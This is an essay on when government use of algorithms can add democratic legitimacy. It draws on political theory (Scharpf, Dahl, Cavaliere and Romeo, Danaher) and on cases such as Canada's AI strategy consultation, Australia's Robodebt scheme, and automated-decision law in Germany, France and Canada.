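# When AI can strengthen democratic legitimacy: human control of the agenda, of algorithmic results and of appeals

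## Democratic legitimacy and the jobs algorithms do in government

Democratic legitimacy makes a public decision rightfully binding on people who did not make it or who disagree with it. Political theorists developed most of their ideas about it with parliaments, ministers and courts in mind. Those ideas must now cover software too, because governments use algorithms to sort public input, forecast the effects of policies, select who receives a benefit and monitor their own staff.

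In October 2025 a Canadian federal ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran a 30-day online consultation on a new national strategy for artificial intelligence. More than 11,300 people took part and gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The ministry analysed the responses with a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment, and with its own pipeline, in which four commercial language models read the submissions and identified common themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages. The government said AI cut the work from many months to a few weeks. It published its summary in February 2026, and the Prime Minister launched the strategy in June. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office described the strategy as built on extensive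 national consultations.

So the government offered the consultation as one of the grounds for the strategy's authority. Suppose a Canadian illustrator answered the survey, asked for stronger protection of creative work, and dislikes the result. Before accepting the strategy as rightful, she might want to know whether answers like hers had any effect, whether the strategy will benefit the country, or whether the ministry handled the responses fairly and openly. Political scientists have a name for the kind of legitimacy each question concerns, but the word "legitimacy" itself needs clarifying first.

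### Being rightful and seeming rightful

A decision has perceived legitimacy if the public regards it as rightful, which is a question of fact. Whether the decision actually is rightful is a normative question that people settle, if they can, by argument.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, connects normative and empirical research on legitimacy through the function legitimacy serves. Every government sometimes needs people to comply with decisions that go against their interests. If they comply only out of fear, the government has to pay for extensive surveillance and punishment, so it depends on many people believing that they ought to comply. Normative theorists examine which arguments could support such a duty, even for someone who could easily evade the rule. Empirical researchers look for evidence that people hold this belief or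 act on it.

Scharpf is wary of both kinds of evidence. People's answers to pollsters are only loosely connected to what they do, and people may obey simply because they fear the penalty. He puts more trust in political behaviour that nobody enforces, such as falling turnout or the rise of parties hostile to the system.

A decision can have one sort of legitimacy without the other. The public may accept a result because nobody has noticed that the software lost a tenth of the comments, or reject one that officials reached carefully. In a 2025 survey by the polling firm Abacus Data, 52 percent of Canadians said they did not trust the federal government to oversee AI in a way that protects the public. This suggests that Canadians might receive the strategy poorly, but it is not evidence of whether ISED sorted their answers properly.

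### Input, output and throughput

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) identifies two main kinds of normative argument for legitimacy in modern Western democracies. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what citizens want, or "government by the people". Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve common problems, or "government for the people", and includes protecting rights against an overbearing majority.

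The UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping shows how bots can distort public input. The health department classed 77 percent of almost 120,000 responses as the work of bots and left them out of its analysis, as Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. Nearly all of these responses opposed restrictions on vapes. Had officials counted them, they would have mistaken the views of whoever ran the bots for those of the public. But excluding suspected bots is also risky, because any real person the department mistook for a bot lost their say.

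The European Central Bank is an example of output legitimacy. Under a treaty, it must keep prices stable, but no voter or minister tells it how. Its day-to-day legitimacy rests mostly on whether it succeeds. This kind of output legitimacy still depends on earlier democratic input. Scharpf traces the bank's authority to an agreement among elected governments, and notes that national legislatures can normally take back the independence they grant to central banks and regulators.

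Scharpf accepts that good results and participation can trade off against each other, as scholars often assume, but he denies that strength in one can fully make up for weakness in the other. This matters for software because governments usually justify it by speed and cost. Reading 64,600 responses in weeks is a gain in capacity, but it doesn't show whether the illustrator's answer made any difference. Scharpf adds that higher stakes require stronger justification, so a policy that affects life, liberty or property needs more than one that leaves everybody better off. By that standard, using an algorithm to stop somebody's income needs stronger justification than using one to sort comments under headings.

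The political scientist Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, applied the term "throughput legitimacy" to the "black box" of governing between citizens' input and the resulting policies. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge a process by its accountability (whether policy-makers must explain themselves and face consequences), transparency, inclusiveness and openness to outside groups.

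By these measures ISED's record is mixed. The ministry published the raw consultation data and the individual reports of its expert task force, which Teresa Scassa counts in its favour in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. This allowed outsiders to redo some of the work. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit analysed the data in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* and found a public divided between AI's economic promise and its risks. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist (2026) compared the experts' 32 papers with the government's account of them and found that blunt advice had turned into balanced "government-speak". Geist also relied on AI summaries, and his comparison cannot show whether officials or the government's models softened the advice. Readers can, however, check his findings against the published papers.

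ISED did not disclose other parts of the process. It said its pipeline put at least 90 percent of responses into the right category, but BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the ministry had not explained its prompts or what it counted as success. According to the summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but it gave no number.

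Schmidt and Wood think that throughput works asymmetrically. Even a flawless process cannot make up for bad results or absent citizens, but a bad one can discredit both a policy and the participation that went into it. They also warn against treating the standards as a checklist, because the standards can conflict.

### Dahl's criteria for a democratic process

These labels sort arguments about legitimacy, but they are rather abstract for someone who has to design a procedure. The American political theorist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, is more concrete. He imagines an association whose members regard one another as equally qualified to take part in its decisions, and works out what its constitution would have to provide:

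- Effective participation: before a decision, all members have an equal and real chance to make their views known to the others.
- Voting equality: everyone can vote, and all votes count the same.
- Enlightened understanding: within reasonable limits of time, everyone has an equal and real chance to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- Control of the agenda: the members alone decide how matters come up for decision and, if they choose, which matters.
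- Inclusion: all, or nearly all, adult permanent residents have these rights.

Dahl uses a hypothetical plot to show why democracy needs a separate requirement for control of the agenda. A few members of a group want the largest property owners always to win. They propose a constitution that gives everybody a voice, a vote and the chance to learn, but lets meetings discuss only what an executive committee has put on the agenda. Only the largest property owners may sit on that committee. Every vote would be free and fair, but members would never vote on a proposal against the owners' interests.

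Because Dahl's criterion includes the words "if they choose", members can let somebody else draw up the agenda as long as they keep the final say over it. In a country, they have little alternative. Dahl regards electing top officials, whom voters can later dismiss, as the only feasible way for millions of people to control what government takes up, though he calls it highly imperfect. In the Canadian consultation, ISED set an agenda before anyone responded by choosing the 26 questions and the eight policy areas behind them. The sorting then helped to shape a second agenda, the themes that reached the people writing the strategy.

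Dahl's demand for understanding is compatible with treating all members as equally qualified, because he holds that they are equally qualified only if they have had adequate opportunity to inquire, discuss and deliberate. He requires that opportunity but does not require members to prove what they know. When an algorithm has a part in the decision, citizens need some grasp of the policy and also of how the software produced the figures or themes in front of them. Otherwise they cannot tell a finding from an artefact of the method.

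Dahl admits that no state has ever fully met these criteria, and he offers them as a standard to measure against. That seems the right way to apply them to software too. The fair comparison for a consultation sorted by language models is one sorted by overworked staff who skim and get tired, rather than a perfect reading that no ministry has ever carried out.

### What algorithms do in public decisions

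An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn data into a result. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AI already helps governments allocate resources and informs courts and bureaucracies. These uses vary widely, but most involve one of four jobs.

An algorithm can represent a situation, for instance by mapping where poor households live or by condensing thousands of comments into themes. The Italian Senate has described using AI to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible filibusters, so that staff can compare the substance faster (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). An algorithm can also predict the effect of a choice, such as how many more families would qualify for a benefit if the income limit rose, or how likely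 a migrant is to disappear if released from detention. In both cases, a person still has to weigh the information and decide.

In selection, a program decides individual cases. For example, parliament creates a housing benefit and sets who qualifies, and the program then decides which applicants get the money. In supervision, software acts as a manager would, assigning work to officials, monitoring their decisions or flagging any who depart from the norm. In both cases, the algorithm's result replaces a decision that a person would otherwise have made.

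Classifying a system requires looking at what officials do with its output, because its role in practice can differ from its official purpose. A caseworker with four minutes for each file may follow the risk score every time, in which case a tool meant for prediction is doing selection. A tool meant for representation can also determine what gets decided. If nobody reads the original comments, an issue that the software missed will never come up for decision, and no one will know that it was raised.

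The type of software also matters. Fixed-rule software applies conditions written by a person, such as a payment for every household below a certain income, and anyone with the rule and the facts can check the result by hand. Statistical prediction software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new ones, so a person's score depends on what happened to similar people. Language models learn from large amounts of text and can read, sort and summarise ordinary writing on instruction. The UK Department for Transport, for example, uses them to match consultation responses to themes that people have checked, as Computer Weekly explains in *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the instruction, and a fluent summary may still omit something important.

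Officials can use machines to read policy texts in ways that range from pasting a document into a chat window to having a statistical model draw a rough map of an archive too large for anyone to read. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) ran 63 United Nations documents through four machine-reading methods and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. The choice trades speed and cost against depth and oversight, and it shapes the evidence a government acts on, so they treat it as a decision that officials must make and answer for.

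Some legal scholars go further and argue that algorithms can add to democratic legitimacy, as long as people keep certain powers over them. Citizens, directly or through their representatives, would have to control which issues reach public institutions and which of those go to an algorithm. They would also have to be able to evaluate the results, and to challenge a result, or the use of the algorithm altogether, and have it changed.

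## The argument that human control lets algorithms add legitimacy

The legal scholars Paolo Cavaliere and Graziella Romeo make this argument in *From Poisons to Antidotes*. They compare government software with democracies that populism has already damaged, whereas its critics tend to compare it with an ideal democracy. Cavaliere and Romeo think algorithms could help repair the damage.

### From populism to algorithms

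Cavaliere and Romeo describe populists as setting "the people" against an enemy, such as the bureaucracy or an ethnic minority, and treating the majority as the only rightful ruler. Populists therefore see courts, opposition parties and independent agencies as obstacles to the people's will, and attack them. The studies that Cavaliere and Romeo cite link populist government to fewer civil liberties, more corruption and worse results in areas such as basic welfare and gender equality.

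European countries have often turned to technocracy, or government by experts, as a remedy. Experts may well produce better policies, but Cavaliere and Romeo doubt that they can repair the procedures. Technocrats claim to know what works, so like populists, who claim to speak for the whole people, they see little need for parties that represent different groups and bargain with one another. An algorithm that made political decisions by itself would have the same defect.

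Cavaliere and Romeo therefore give algorithms a smaller role. Politicians still choose the aims, and the algorithm helps the public see the consequences of that choice. The theory of legitimacy they adopt requires that citizens can take part as equals and that the outcome fits the reasons people gave for it in the debate. Suppose parliament cuts a housing benefit because ministers say the cut will push people into work. If a forecast shows that hardly anyone would find a job, the cut does not fit its justification, even if the vote was fair.

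Cavaliere and Romeo, who draw on Dahl, argue that algorithms add legitimacy only if citizens control, through parliament, which issues go to an algorithm, and can evaluate and challenge the results. They also require citizens to understand those issues and have some idea of how the algorithm handles them. Their condition about control is narrower than Dahl's, because a parliament could approve every piece of government software and still debate only what ministers put in front of it.

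### The asylum forecast

Cavaliere and Romeo's main example is an imagined tool that predicts how likely a migrant is to face torture or inhuman treatment after being sent home. It would use past decisions by the authorities to estimate how safe each country of origin is. Many scholars want to keep such tools out of asylum cases, because a wrong assumption can lead to a death and because they expect human judgement to be fairer. Cavaliere and Romeo accept the danger but see another use for the tool in showing the public how many people a given expulsion policy would expose to torture or death.

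The tool assigns a probability of ill-treatment to each person whom the policy would expel, and the sum of those probabilities is the expected number of victims. In an invented example, a policy that expels 10,000 people at an average risk of 3 percent would have 300 expected victims. If a stricter test for calling a country safe lowered the forecast to 100, parliament could debate the change using specific numbers.

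But the tool learns from officials' past decisions, and officials may never find out what happened to the people they sent back. If they recognised only half of those in real danger, a tool that copied their decisions would forecast 150 victims instead of 300. A constant undercount would still allow a fair comparison between two policies. But if officials were readier to disbelieve applicants from one country than from another, the comparison would also be misleading, and expulsions would look safest where officials had been most sceptical. Cavaliere and Romeo favour the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's proposal to set rival models against each other, but models that all learn from the same decisions would share this error.

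So the number informs citizens only if they know where it came from. That makes understanding a demanding condition, and general education about technology, which Cavaliere and Romeo recommend, seems unlikely to meet it without a plain explanation of the particular tool.

### Results, voters and tools that nobody can explain

Cavaliere and Romeo emphasize output legitimacy most, but they don't claim that it is enough. They say inputs show what a society needs and outputs show whether the government met those needs. That fits Scharpf's view that strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. It also fits the example, since somebody has to decide that the tool should count victims of torture rather than, say, demand for housing.

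In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher warns that if only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses as long as this made its verdicts more accurate. He also borrows the philosopher David Estlund's argument that if good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some group knows best how to reach them, then it seems that this group should rule. If software replaces the group, the result is what Danaher calls algocracy, a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in public decisions.

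Cavaliere and Romeo are less convincing about where the inputs come from. They suggest that data about daily life, such as how residents use a city's streets and services, can connect citizens with policymaking much as taking part in public debate does. But a council can learn from records of bus journeys where people travel without learning whether they think the fare is fair or where else they would go if there were a bus.

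Cavaliere and Romeo also welcome the prospect that policymakers will no longer need to cater to voters' "often irrational and detrimental concerns". If they mean concerns based on factual mistakes, their view is compatible with popular control. A voter who supports expulsions because she believes nobody comes to harm has a reason to want the forecast, and after reading it she can vote as she likes. But some voters will know the figures and still want fewer arrivals. If officials or their software dismiss that wish as irrational, they take away the voters' control over the agenda, which the argument depends on. A country may have good reason to overrule such voters, for instance because its constitution forbids sending people to be tortured. The authority to do so then comes from the law and the courts, not from the algorithm.

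A populist majority poses a harder problem. Cavaliere and Romeo admit that no politician would welcome an automated fact-checker, and they propose letting parliament control what algorithms do. But a populist party that wins an election would hold that control. It could decide what the asylum tool counts and whether anybody publishes the total. Unless the opposition, the courts or an independent auditor can also demand the figures, parliamentary control can restrain a populist majority only if that majority consents.

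Cavaliere and Romeo argue that a tool nobody can fully explain could still make government more accountable, because the tool's transparency and the policy's accountability are separate matters. In their view, parliament should get the tool's source code and an account of how it works, but even without following every calculation, parliament can check how the tool's use affects people, above all their fundamental rights.

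Judging an algorithm by its results works when those results become known. A tax agency learns from each audit whether the taxpayer owed money, although it learns nothing about the taxpayers it did not audit. The method works badly for expulsions, because the people who suffer the consequences are abroad and may be dead. A good average result also does not help someone who thinks the authorities got her own case wrong.

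### Reasons that people can follow

Danaher objects that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that this reliance limits both. His concern is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how a system reasons. He distinguishes this from the worry that governments collect and use data in secret.

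Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with room. Workers know the system is meant to store goods efficiently, but they cannot find anything without its directions. He fears that officials could likewise adopt one useful tool after another until nobody can make public decisions without them.

Danaher argues that people picked out by a government's software need to be able to examine the factors behind the choice, though not every technical detail, because the state uses force against them. In his view, a rough explanation is not enough, such as telling taxpayers that the software picks out those most likely to evade tax. Trade secrets and official secrecy make this scrutiny difficult, and so does machine learning, which can produce results that its own programmers cannot explain. Even a simple program becomes hard to follow once it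 depends on a dozen others.

Human review doesn't satisfy him either. A citizen or judge who wanted to question the tool would need specialists to explain it, so power would pass from the algorithm to the specialists.

The Canadian consultation suggests that he is somewhat too pessimistic. BetaKit and Geist could check the official account because the ministry had published its material. The illustrator still has to rely on someone, but she can choose among outsiders who are free to contradict the government and each other. This is far from rule by experts, but it requires the government to publish its material, which is simple for survey answers and much harder for asylum files.

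Danaher does not want governments to remove these systems. He concedes that they can help understaffed tax agencies find fraud, and that careful design might make them less biased than officials. He thinks governments have to weigh those gains against the loss of participation and understanding, and he doubts that any single reform would let them avoid this trade-off.

Other philosophers dispute how much understanding legitimacy requires. Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. He adds that algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so critics of algocracy need a new foundation for their objection. That may be true of a society governed by software alone. But a ministry keeps its duties when it buys a tool,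 and it is at fault if opacity prevents it from giving reasons it owes.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that a democratic community must be able to establish whether its government is legitimate. Citizens therefore need explanations they can reasonably grasp, but they don't need a technical account of how an inscrutable model works. This is close to Danaher's middle level of detail. Lazar and Danaher differ mainly over how likely governments are to provide such explanations.

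Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari argue that the officials and courts that apply the law have authority only if their decisions serve the legislature's aims, rest on reasons that connect those aims with the facts of the case, and make those reasons accessible to the public. People must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. The police may fine a driver for exceeding the speed limit, but not for driving a model that statistics associate with speeding. A machine-learning score resembles the second kind of fine because it depends on how similar people behaved, and often nobody can say which similarities mattered.

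*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on their work and treats reasons that affected people can understand as equal in importance to accuracy and safety.

This objection succeeds against one use of the asylum tool but not the other. An official who refuses an applicant because the authorities refused people like her has given no reason specific to her. A forecast for the whole policy doesn't decide anyone's case, so it doesn't need to give such a reason. Cavaliere and Romeo's example shows their argument at its strongest, but it gives little support to software that selects individuals.

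Beckman and his colleagues also allow more use of algorithms than their premises suggest. A police officer who matches a driver to the photograph on her licence rarely explains how, so a roadside camera that does the same doesn't deprive her of an explanation she would usually get. More generally, they would accept tools that cannot give reasons if the institutions around them can. Authorities must publicly justify the decision to introduce the tool, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use machine learning. Their position is therefore fairly close to that of Cavaliere and Romeo, who also rely on parliamentary control and a way to challenge results.

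### Who controls the procedure

In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman (2019) distrusts such procedures. He argues that governments and companies adopt algorithms because they value efficiency above all else, and that they will make any safeguard serve efficiency too. Impact assessments and explanations, in his view, then become paperwork that protects the organisation. He points to companies that responded to civil rights law with compliance procedures that protected employers more than they advanced workers' equality. Ben Green has since made a related criticism of rules that require an official to oversee the algorithm.

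Cavaliere and Romeo reply that they, too, look at results, and that this gives parliament and the public something to debate. But they understate Waldman's demand. He wants the law to set substantive standards, such as equality, and independent auditors to examine the model itself. In his view, systems that fail should not be used.

One of his examples shows why checking outcomes alone may not be enough. Researchers trained a program on photographs they had labelled "dog" or "wolf". It sorted many new pictures correctly, but it had learned to detect snow, which is more common in pictures of wolves. Anyone who checked only the results could have approved the program without noticing that it might mistake a dog in snow for a wolf.

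Waldman's argument is weaker when he calls algorithmic decisions illegitimate. He defines legitimacy as the "socially constructed" propriety of an authority, which is close to perceived legitimacy. By that definition, an unfair system would become legitimate once enough people accepted it, which is surely not what he means. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes a similar but broader complaint that critics of automated decisions, including Waldman, invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy behind it. This confusion about legitimacy doesn't undermine his suspicion of procedure.

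It also affects who has to prove what. Waldman presumes that an algorithm is illegitimate until someone shows that it serves more than efficiency and innovation. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, say agencies should adopt a tool only when it enhances the basis of their legitimacy. Cavaliere and Romeo show at most that a tool could do so, which would not satisfy Calo and Citron's rule.

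Efficiency can also remove the informal safeguard of dissent among officials. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and sometimes resist. An immigration officer may resist an order that software would carry out ten thousand times. This matters for an argument about populism because a tool that one government builds with good intentions passes to the next, which may be populist.

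The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han criticise the picture of citizens that much research on AI and democracy takes for granted. In that research, individuals set their interests aside, reason about the common good and reach agreement, often in small assemblies of randomly chosen people. Farrell and Han think that people mostly enter politics as members of groups with interests to defend, and that democracy survives because the losers expect another chance and so keep negotiating. They describe ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. The coalition held together, which Farrell and Han attribute to years of regular meetings in which its leaders had practised settling differences. The leaders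 could not have got that practice from an AI summary of members' opinions, although a summary could have described the split.

This criticism applies only partly to Cavaliere and Romeo. They defend parties and parliaments against populists, and they think that representative bodies can often challenge an algorithm better than individuals can. But their asylum example imagines a voter considering a number alone. Farrell and Han offer a better model, the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate over a new algorithm at first, but then had to include patients and donors' families. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Getting citizens to understand and control an algorithm will probably be just as slow and quarrelsome.

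### Informing a decision or binding it

Cavaliere and Romeo want algorithms to inform political choices, but their account also covers software that selects who gets a benefit, and there the output takes effect instead of only informing a decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) are stricter in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, which studies systems that condense many people's opinions into a statement of what a group thinks. They argue that such statements can help a public understand itself and can put pressure on politicians, but should never bind anyone. Their warning example comes from a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

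They give three reasons. First, anybody can understand "one person, one vote", and everybody knows that the others understand it too, but nobody can verify in the same way that a language model gave each contribution equal weight. Second, voters can hold a minister to what she said and dismiss her, whereas a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything and bears no liability for it. Third, people in a democracy authorise their rulers conditionally, and few would feel qualified to withdraw that authority from a system they believed to be far wiser than themselves.

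Better technology might weaken the objection about equal weight, for instance if researchers could trace each contribution through to the final statement. But it would strengthen the worry about deference, since people have more reason to stop arguing with a more reliable system.

Their argument applies less clearly to fixed-rule software, because parliament can itself set the rule that produces the binding output. Statistical selection is closer to what they have in mind, because the binding criterion comes from the data.

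An algorithm meant to inform a decision can also easily become partly binding without anyone noticing. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of participants would approve of giving AI 25 percent of the weight in a decision and politicians 75 percent. If those weights worked like votes on a yes-or-no question, the AI would do more than advise, because a proposal it supported would pass with the support of just over a third of politicians, while one it opposed would need just over two-thirds.

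### What would show the argument right or wrong

Cavaliere and Romeo offer a theory without an empirical test, and more recent work hasn't supplied one. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, list many ways in which AI might strengthen democracy, but they call all of them conditional and say their framework still lacks empirical validation. They also say that a claim about effects would need a definite intervention, an outcome, a comparison, and good grounds for attributing the difference to the intervention, none of which comes from explaining why a model produced its output.

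Suppose a ministry introduces the asylum forecast, publishes it and lets parliament question it, and the debate improves. The improvement may have come entirely from the publication and questioning, which would have been possible with an estimate by human analysts too. A fair test would therefore compare ministries with and without the tool, and within each group those with and without the public controls. If the argument is right, the tool will help only where the controls exist.

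No such test can measure legitimacy directly. As Mentxaka and colleagues say, causal evidence can inform democratic judgement but cannot decide which aims are legitimate, and a survey would capture only whether people accept a decision. Evidence can, however, show whether Cavaliere and Romeo's conditions hold in practice:

- Understanding: people who have read the forecast can say what it counts and which past cases it relies on. If they merely trust or distrust it more, the condition has failed.
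- Control: parliament has at some point refused a tool, narrowed its use or withdrawn it. An unbroken run of approvals would suggest that it controls very little.
- Challenge: well-founded complaints change the result, and the agency then corrects similar cases that nobody complained about.
- Results: forecasts roughly match what later happened, according to someone other than the ministry, and politicians sometimes change a policy because of them.

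If careful governments keep failing to meet these conditions, the argument may be sound in theory but offers little guidance. The argument is wrong if they meet the conditions and the tool still adds no legitimacy beyond what the same controls achieve without it.

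## Deciding which decisions may be given to an algorithm

Authorisation means that an accountable body decides in advance that a given task may go to an algorithm. Agencies often skip this step. They reason that parliament has already given them the power to decide who gets, say, a housing benefit, so whether a clerk or a program decides is merely an operational choice.

### Whether a power to decide includes a power to automate

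The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), largely accepts this reasoning. For years UK law restricted serious decisions about people made without human involvement, but exempted decisions authorised by law. In *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), the ICO said that the authorising law did not have to mention automation. An agency with a statutory or common law power to do something could automate the work if automation was reasonable in the circumstances and the most appropriate way to achieve its purpose.

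Parliament loosened the restriction in 2025, and it now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator, the ICO, keeps to its view for those decisions in its draft guidance *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). For public authorities in general, the ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) requires the authority to name the task or power it relies on and establish that no less intrusive method would reasonably do. Greater speed or consistency is not enough by itself to make automation necessary, although those are the reasons governments usually give.

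The weakness is that the agency that wants the software also judges whether the software is needed. Cavaliere and Romeo would have parliament decide that, as well as how far the automation goes and what procedure applies to it. They point out that governments have hardly ever obtained formal permission from an elected body before automating welfare decisions.

The regulator's position has some merit, because no parliament could pass a law for every spreadsheet, and a statute that named particular tools would soon be out of date. But a program can change an agency's power as well as how the agency exercises it. Legislators who let "the department" decide probably picture an official who can notice that a case is odd.

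An Australian tax case shows that the difference can matter in law. An official used a computer template to write to a taxpayer named Pintarich, telling him that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded the interest. In 2018 the Federal Court held by two judges to one that the letter did not bind the tax office, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. Citizens may lose in such cases if there are no clear rules on what counts as a decision.

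Some legislatures have given general permission for automated decisions. The UK Parliament did so for social security in 1998, and Australian law lets the head of the responsible department use computer programs for any decision under its social security legislation. Australia's experience suggests that such a general permission does very little to settle which decisions should be automated.

### Robodebt

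Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The government had the power to recover overpayments and to use computers, but not to calculate the debts as it did.

Australia paid unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depended on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's records with its own. If they differed and the person did not supply details such as payslips, the department used income averaging, which meant dividing the annual figure evenly among the fortnights and treating the result as actual earnings.

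Suppose, using invented and simplified rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives A$500 in each, or A$6,500 in all. The program averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$50. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

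Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people on unemployment benefit seldom have. The department had used the method before, but its staff had usually looked into discrepancies and could ask employers for records. From 2016 the department automated most of the process, and recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips at least five years old. Staff had once examined about 20,000 cases a year, but the department was now sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

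According to the Federal Court, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Two mothers told the later Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in the individual cases without appealing, but went on averaging. It stopped only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

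The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The 2015 cabinet proposal had not disclosed that the scheme would need new legislation. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why his officials had dropped their earlier view that new legislation was needed. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a body with the power to audit that automation, and access for independent experts to the rules the software applies.

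The government promised in 2020 to refund what it had collected, and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2024 the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had at first declined to act, said it would investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Evidence from the Royal Commission helped lawyers reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

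Robodebt used fixed-rule software, and anyone could have found its flaw with simple arithmetic. To make the scheme lawful, ministers would have had to ask parliament to pass a law treating a person's average income as her income in each fortnight. Opposition members could then have asked about people who worked for only half the year. Parliament might still have passed the bill, making the scheme lawful but no less unfair. But ministers would have had to defend the rule in public before the government applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. Authorisation is therefore most useful when it covers the rule and the data as well as the use of a computer.

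### What the law requires in Germany, France and Canada

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law lets her choose among outcomes, such as fining a shopkeeper or only warning him. She has a margin of assessment when courts defer to her judgement about whether a vague legal term applies, as they often do with examiners who mark state examinations.

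The legal provision can be a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament, as it is for Germany's online vehicle registration. So section 35a guarantees that someone with law-making power has approved the automation, but not that parliament has, which is what Cavaliere and Romeo want. Separate rules for taxes and social benefits are looser, and permit full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. In social benefits cases, the authority must still consider any relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automated procedure would have missed.

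Section 35a also applies only to fully automated decisions, so an agency can avoid it by having an official approve each result, however quickly.

In 2018 a group of French senators challenged a law that widened the use of algorithms as the sole basis for decisions about individuals. They argued that an administration that relied on self-learning software would be handing over its power to make rules. The Constitutional Council upheld the law that June because of safeguards such as the authority's duty to tell people that an algorithm made the decision and people's right to appeal.

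The Council added that the official body responsible for the algorithm must control it and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it processed her case. It concluded that such a decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval.

This still allows some machine learning. An agency could train a model on past cases, freeze it so that it no longer revises its own rules, and then test and approve it. The requirement to explain results is harder to meet, because an official's approval doesn't satisfy it if nobody can say why the frozen model scored one applicant above another. The French rule is thus close to what Danaher and Lazar ask for, except that the Council made it a condition of using the software at all.

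Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and the government has revised it several times, including in 2023 and 2025. It binds most federal departments and covers systems that make an administrative decision about a person or business, or an assessment that contributes to one. Before using such a system, a department answers a questionnaire about it and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four impact levels:

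- Level I: little or no impact, with effects that are brief and reversible.
- Level II: moderate impact, with effects that are short-term and probably reversible.
- Level III: high impact, with effects that last and are difficult to reverse.
- Level IV: very high impact, with effects that are permanent.

Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements, such as more thorough outside review. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

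The department scores its own system, and its answers can lower the system's level. The questionnaire gives one score for risk and another for precautions, such as consultation and data checks. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for precautions, it may take 15 percent off its risk score. Level III begins just above 50 percent, so a system with a risk score of 55 percent would fall to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The discount rewards good preparation, but it doesn't make the people affected by the system any easier to compensate. Waldman would recognise the danger that departments complete the paperwork without protecting those people.

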